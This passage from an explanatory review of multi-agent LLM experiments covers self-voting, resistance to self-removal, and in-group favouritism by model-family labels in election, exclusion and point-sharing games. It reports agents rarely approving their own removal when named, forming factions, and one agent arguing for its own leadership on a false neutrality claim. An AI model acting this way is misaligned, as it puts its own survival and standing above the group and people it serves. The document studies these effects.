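| Own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The notes affected agents' willingness to remove themselves much more than their willingness to remove others. When the lake could feed only four, the rate at which voters approved their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91.2%, depending on the note. A self-interested vote in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of a lasting trait in the model.

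Besides appealing to duty, the duty note endorsed removing members when the group's survival required it and promised that the community's survival would reward the sacrifice. Rehm therefore treats its effect as an upper limit on what wording can do. But the note hardly changed agents' votes when the lake could feed everyone and removing a member would save nobody.

#### Naming the agent at risk

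A further test shows how much depends on what the ballot displays. Rehm took a law from one of the games and altered it so that it would remove an agent only if the fish stock later fell to a low level. The information given to voters showed which agent would be caught, but they had to work this out from the agents' catches. In some versions, Rehm added a sentence that named the agent:

| Approval of a removal that would happen later | Agent not named | Agent named |
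|---|---|---|
| Removing another agent | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| Removing the voter | 53.8% | 15.3% |

When the agent to be removed wasn't named, agents approved their own removal almost as often as anyone else's. Naming the agent barely affected votes to remove others, but it cut approval of the voter's own removal by more than 38 points. The voter faced the same danger in both versions. As with Ali's proposers, agents acted differently when told outright something they could have worked out for themselves.

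The wording and position of a reward could therefore affect self-voting as much as its size. Hota and Jokinen showed NomicLaw's agents the running scores every round, which may have given the points more influence than mentioning them once in the rules would have.

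## Election experiments: do agents back their own kind?

In a group with several copies of each model, an agent that doesn't vote for itself may vote for another copy of its own model. That vote would count as peer support, although it could be just as partial as a self-vote. Del Giudice and colleagues tested for this favouritism in groups of nine to twenty-five agents. The groups did not divide by model family when agents couldn't see which family the others belonged to, but they split along family labels when these were visible, even if the labels were false.

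### Two games without prizes

In each round of Leader Election, every agent votes for one agent, possibly itself, and sends its vote and a short message to exactly two others. Each agent reads only the messages addressed to it. A leader needs at least three-quarters of the votes, and the group fails if it hasn't elected one after 20 rounds. In Exclusion, about two-thirds of the remaining agents must name the same agent to remove it. The group succeeds once it has shrunk to the size of its smallest original family.

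The agents used fairly small open models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM families. The experimenters ran 50 games in each set-up and varied what the prompt said about model families. Some groups saw no family labels, some saw true ones, and some saw labels shuffled so that every agent had a false one. The experimenters also repeated the labelled versions with colours such as teal and coral in place of family names.

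Del Giudice and colleagues call these games "no-stakes" because the whole group succeeds or fails together and no agent earns anything for itself. But agents read in their prompts that the leader will speak to humans for the group and pass on their orders, and that a removed agent stops participating. In Rehm's fishery, describing a removal was enough to change how agents voted, so some agents here may also have voted as if they had something to lose.

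### How votes become clusters

The analysis starts with a graph that links each agent to the agents it wrote to:

strength of the link from A to B = times B's next vote matches the vote A sent it ÷ times A wrote to B

If A writes to B four times and B's next vote matches A's after three of those messages, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.75. The ratio is the average link strength between agents with the same label divided by the average between agents with different labels, so it is 1 if labels make no difference. In evenly divided groups of twelve, true labels raised the ratio from 1.16 to 1.74 in Leader Election and from 1.04 to 2.98 in Exclusion.

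A standard algorithm then finds clusters of agents that agree unusually often, using the number of matching votes but not the labels. Adjusted mutual information measures how well the clusters match the labels. It is about 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Del Giudice and colleagues report "factionalism" only when both the ratio and this score pass statistical tests.

These measures reflect whom agents talk to as well as whom they agree with, because pairs that never exchange a message count as zero in the averages. If every agent followed half the advice it received, whoever sent it, but wrote only to agents with its own label, the group would look completely divided even though no agent gave more weight to advice from its own side. The closest parallel to the self-vote rate would be the share of leader votes that go to candidates with the voter's own label, which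 neither measure captures.

### Agents followed the labels they saw

All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names met the test for factionalism, and none of the 12 without labels did. These are the cluster scores for groups of nine with three agents from each family:

| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
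| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One colour per family | Colours shown | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colours | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The results with colours show that the models' reputations are not the only cause, since no model has a reason to think teal agents are more reliable than coral ones. In Exclusion, colours divided these groups even more sharply than family names did.

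Among the groups with shuffled family names, the clusters also matched the true families in two experiments, both with unequal families of four, three and two. This is a side effect of the shuffling, because with those family sizes, giving every agent a false name forces all the members of one family to share the same false name. The false families therefore partly coincide with the true ones.

The agents' messages also reflect the labels. No message named a model family when there were no labels, but about 60% of messages in Leader Election did when agents had true labels. In one game with false labels, a Qwen agent told in its prompt that it was a GPT agent switched its vote from a candidate labelled Qwen to one labelled GPT and called for a "unified Gpt front".

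### Can agents recognise their family without a label?

Judging experiments suggest that a model may favour text in its own style. To see whether this happens in elections, Del Giudice and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the other agents' messages. Models assigned slightly higher probability to messages from their own family, by at most 0.07 units of log-probability per character. The difference followed the true families regardless of the labels.

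The researchers call this difference small, and it is small compared with the effect of the labels on the clusters, but it adds up over a message. At the top of the range, a 200-character message from the same family would have a log-probability 14 units higher than one of the same length from another family, making it about a million times as probable. Agents may therefore have had enough information to favour their own family's style, but in the groups without labels they didn't form factions on that basis.

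Agents leaned slightly towards their own model family even without labels. In Leader Election, the ratio fell from 1.16 to 0.99 when the experimenters gave all the models the same randomness settings, so the earlier settings probably caused the leaning. In Exclusion, Gemma agents without labels gave a higher probability to votes cast by other Gemma agents. They may not have recognised one another, because copies of one model can also agree by reasoning alike.

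The models also had trouble identifying their own family, naming it correctly in 35% of answers. (Gemma said "Gemini", which counted as wrong.) When the prompt gave them a false family, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%. This makes loyalty to their real family unlikely.

### What the factions cost

| | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Average rounds without labels | Average rounds with true labels |
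|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 agents | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election, 12 agents | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader Election, 25 agents | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion, 9 agents | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion, 12 agents | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Exclusion, 25 agents | 8% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |

The abstract reports that labels increased rounds by 30% and tokens (the units of text that models read and write) by 55%, and lowered success from 96% to 81%. The figures for rounds and success match the averages of the first five rows and leave out the sixth. With all six rows, success falls from 81% to 67%. The token figure seems to include the sixth row, and without it the increase is about 63%.

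The voting rules help explain the delays. A group of nine needs seven votes to elect a leader. If it has three families of three, any two families have only six votes together, so a family that votes as a bloc can stop the other two from electing anyone. Three agents that always voted for themselves could also block an election. In Exclusion, two families can combine to remove the third, but the remaining six agents are then split three against three, and a removal takes four votes, so the group is stuck until an agent votes against its own family.

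In a third version, agents discussed a GPQA-Diamond question, which has a right answer, while electing a leader whose answer became the group's. True labels did harm here too, lowering the success rate from 82% to 75% in groups of nine and from 72% to 64% in groups of twelve. A game counted as a failure if the leader's answer was wrong or if the group elected nobody, so these rates don't show how often labels led a group to a wrong answer. In the game mentioned earlier, where an agent backed a self-voter because they shared a label, both agents had the right answer, but the group never elected a leader.

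### Self-votes in Leader Election

Del Giudice and colleagues do not report how many agents voted for themselves in Leader Election, but some did. In the two published excerpts from the question-answering games, agents received messages reporting six votes by other agents, and four of these were self-votes. Random choice would produce about one self-vote in nine to twelve. Six votes, from excerpts chosen to illustrate the effect of labels, can't give a reliable rate, but they suggest that the self-votes in the full records are worth counting.

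One agent, a Qwen model whose prompt had told it that it was a Nemotron, used that label to promote itself. In the ninth round of a contest between a GPT camp and a Qwen camp, it voted for itself and argued that a Nemotron leader would be neutral. Labels can therefore give an agent an argument for its own candidacy as well as a reason to support another candidate.

The graph can't replace a count of self-votes. If every agent voted for itself in every round, no two agents would ever vote alike, so the analysis would find no factions even though the group could never elect a leader. A group can show strong factions only if some of its agents voted alike, so heavy self-voting would tend to hide factions.

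### When favouritism has a price

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) argues that a group label has little effect when agents must give up points they could keep in order to favour their group. Eight agents, divided into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds in which they shared out points. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agent had to give away all ten points in one version and could keep some in the other.

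Favouritism is the number of points for the agent's own group minus the number for the other group. The label effect is the favouritism that labels add when the agent has no record of earlier rounds, and the history effect is what the record adds on top:

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
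| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect of about three points or more in the free version, and all twelve had a smaller effect in the costly version. The median fell from about six points to about two.

The label effect falls in the costly version partly because an agent that keeps points has fewer to give away. In a test of the prompt's wording, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points and had a label effect of about 2.6. If it gave away the other six with that gap, its own group received about 4.3 points (72%) and the other group 1.7 (28%). In the free version, a gap of 6.2 means a split of 81% to 19%. The label still mattered a good deal to how the agent divided the points it gave away, so "collapse" overstates the change.

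#### Watching how the group behaves

Chen explains the history effect as conformity. In some tests, an invented record of ten rounds replaced the real one. When the record showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in all fifteen OpenAI models. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other side, every model favoured the other side too. Agents seem to have copied what the record showed their group doing, rather than acting out of a fixed loyalty to the group.

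A candidate's record could also outweigh the group's. In one script, each group favoured its own members, but the candidate from the agent's group had been stingy to the agent and the candidate from the other group had been generous. With labels hidden, the eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

Among the newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 split points equally when given only a label, but both favoured their own group by more than five points after reading a record in which each group favoured itself. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own group by only 0.8 points in the same test. In weaker models, the size of the history effect also depends on the prompt's wording. For GPT-4.1 mini, the effect disappeared when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose.

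#### Do the two studies conflict?

The Leader Election results don't directly conflict with Chen's. Agents in Leader Election lost nothing by voting for an agent with the same label, and Chen found large label effects under that condition too. The elections also showed that labels can divide a group over many rounds and slow its decisions.

Conformity may help explain the factions. An agent in Leader Election sees only the messages it receives. If agents write mostly to others with the same label, each will read mainly about votes within its own faction and may conclude that backing the faction is normal. A small initial leaning toward the faction could then grow. Tracking same-label votes round by round would test this, because labels alone should have their full effect from the first round, while the effect of conformity should grow over later rounds.

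Adding a prize for the leader would not necessarily make the elections fairer. In the version of the points game where agents could keep points for themselves, they favoured their group less, partly because they did keep some. With no record to go on, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of the ten points. Keeping points would be equivalent to voting for oneself in an election with a prize, so the prize could replace votes for the family with self-votes. No experiment here has tested this.

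### Distrust of outsiders

Family labels can affect agents' answers as well as their votes. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other agents. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the agents were unlabelled and 16.4% when they were labelled as the model's own family, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate fell significantly, to 6.9%, when the prompt called the agents GPT models. Family labels therefore seem to reduce trust in outsiders more reliably than they increase trust in the agent's own family.

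The outsiders in that comparison were always "GPT models", so distrust of GPT in particular could explain some of the fall. But the rate fell further, to 4.2%, when the experimenters divided agents into meaningless blue and green groups.

A lone agent with the right answer can make other models more likely to adopt the wrong one if its label places it in a different group. Averaged over three kinds of label, models adopted the wrong answer of a majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% of the time when one agent from the other group gave the right answer. In a mixed-model group with visible labels, an agent in Claude's position on the six-star question might therefore find it harder to persuade the others.

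Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects, but it didn't prevent factions in the elections. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents reasoned at length, sometimes for more than 10,000 characters before a single vote. Reasoning can reveal that the majority is wrong when a question has a right answer, but agents choosing a leader for a group of near-strangers may find no better basis for their vote than a shared label.

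Agents don't favour their own kind in every setting. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between agents in a simulated market. The odds of an email being classed as misaligned were 1.12 times as high when sender and receiver came from the same provider, with a margin of error from 0.74 to 1.68. When a GPT model classified the emails, the figure rose to 1.71, which would mean agents treated their own kind worse. The study calls the question unresolved.

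### Choosing leaders by their plans

Candidates in Leader Election have no programme, so voters may rely on labels. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave voters more information in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. In each group of eight agents sharing a fishery, four candidates with personas ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed plans for managing the fish. The other four agents voted on the plans without seeing the personas.

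Candidates could not vote, so the study has no self-votes to count. As in the lottery of Alon and colleagues, agents are either voters or candidates, but here the roles are fixed. The study also can't show whether agents back their own model family, because every agent in a simulation ran on the same model.

The voters responded to what the candidates proposed. The two candidates with the most cooperative personas received most of the votes, and the competitive candidate often received none. Groups with elected leaders kept their fishery going more than twice as long as groups without leaders.

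However, agents may still use labels even when they have something better to judge by. On GPQA-Diamond, voters could compare the candidates' answers and reasoning, but true labels still produced cluster scores of 0.32 and 0.35 in groups of twelve, slightly above the 0.30 and 0.31 in Leader Election. In groups of nine, the scores were lower than in Leader Election.

### Mixed groups with visible labels

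Agents in mixed-model groups voted for themselves less often in NomicLaw, but an agent with a low self-vote rate can still favor its own model family. In a hypothetical group of nine, with three agents from each of three families, one agent might give 20% of its votes to itself, 60% to the two other members of its family and 20% to the remaining six agents. Its self-vote rate would be only nine percentage points above the 11% expected by chance, but 80% of its votes would go to its own family, compared with 33% by chance.

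A fuller measure would therefore count family votes separately:

family-vote rate = votes for other agents with the voter's label ÷ all votes for other agents

The agent in the example has a family-vote rate of 75%, against a chance level of 25%. Researchers would need to compare the rate with and without labels, because agents may also vote for relatives whose proposals are best.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing family labels only to the software that manages the group, not to the agents. Their results support this for the small open models they tested, but nobody has run the same elections with models such as GPT-6 Astra, which ignored bare labels in the points game. Hiding labels would do less to reduce self-voting, since GPT-5 cast 81% of its votes for its own answers even when the ballot hid who wrote each answer.
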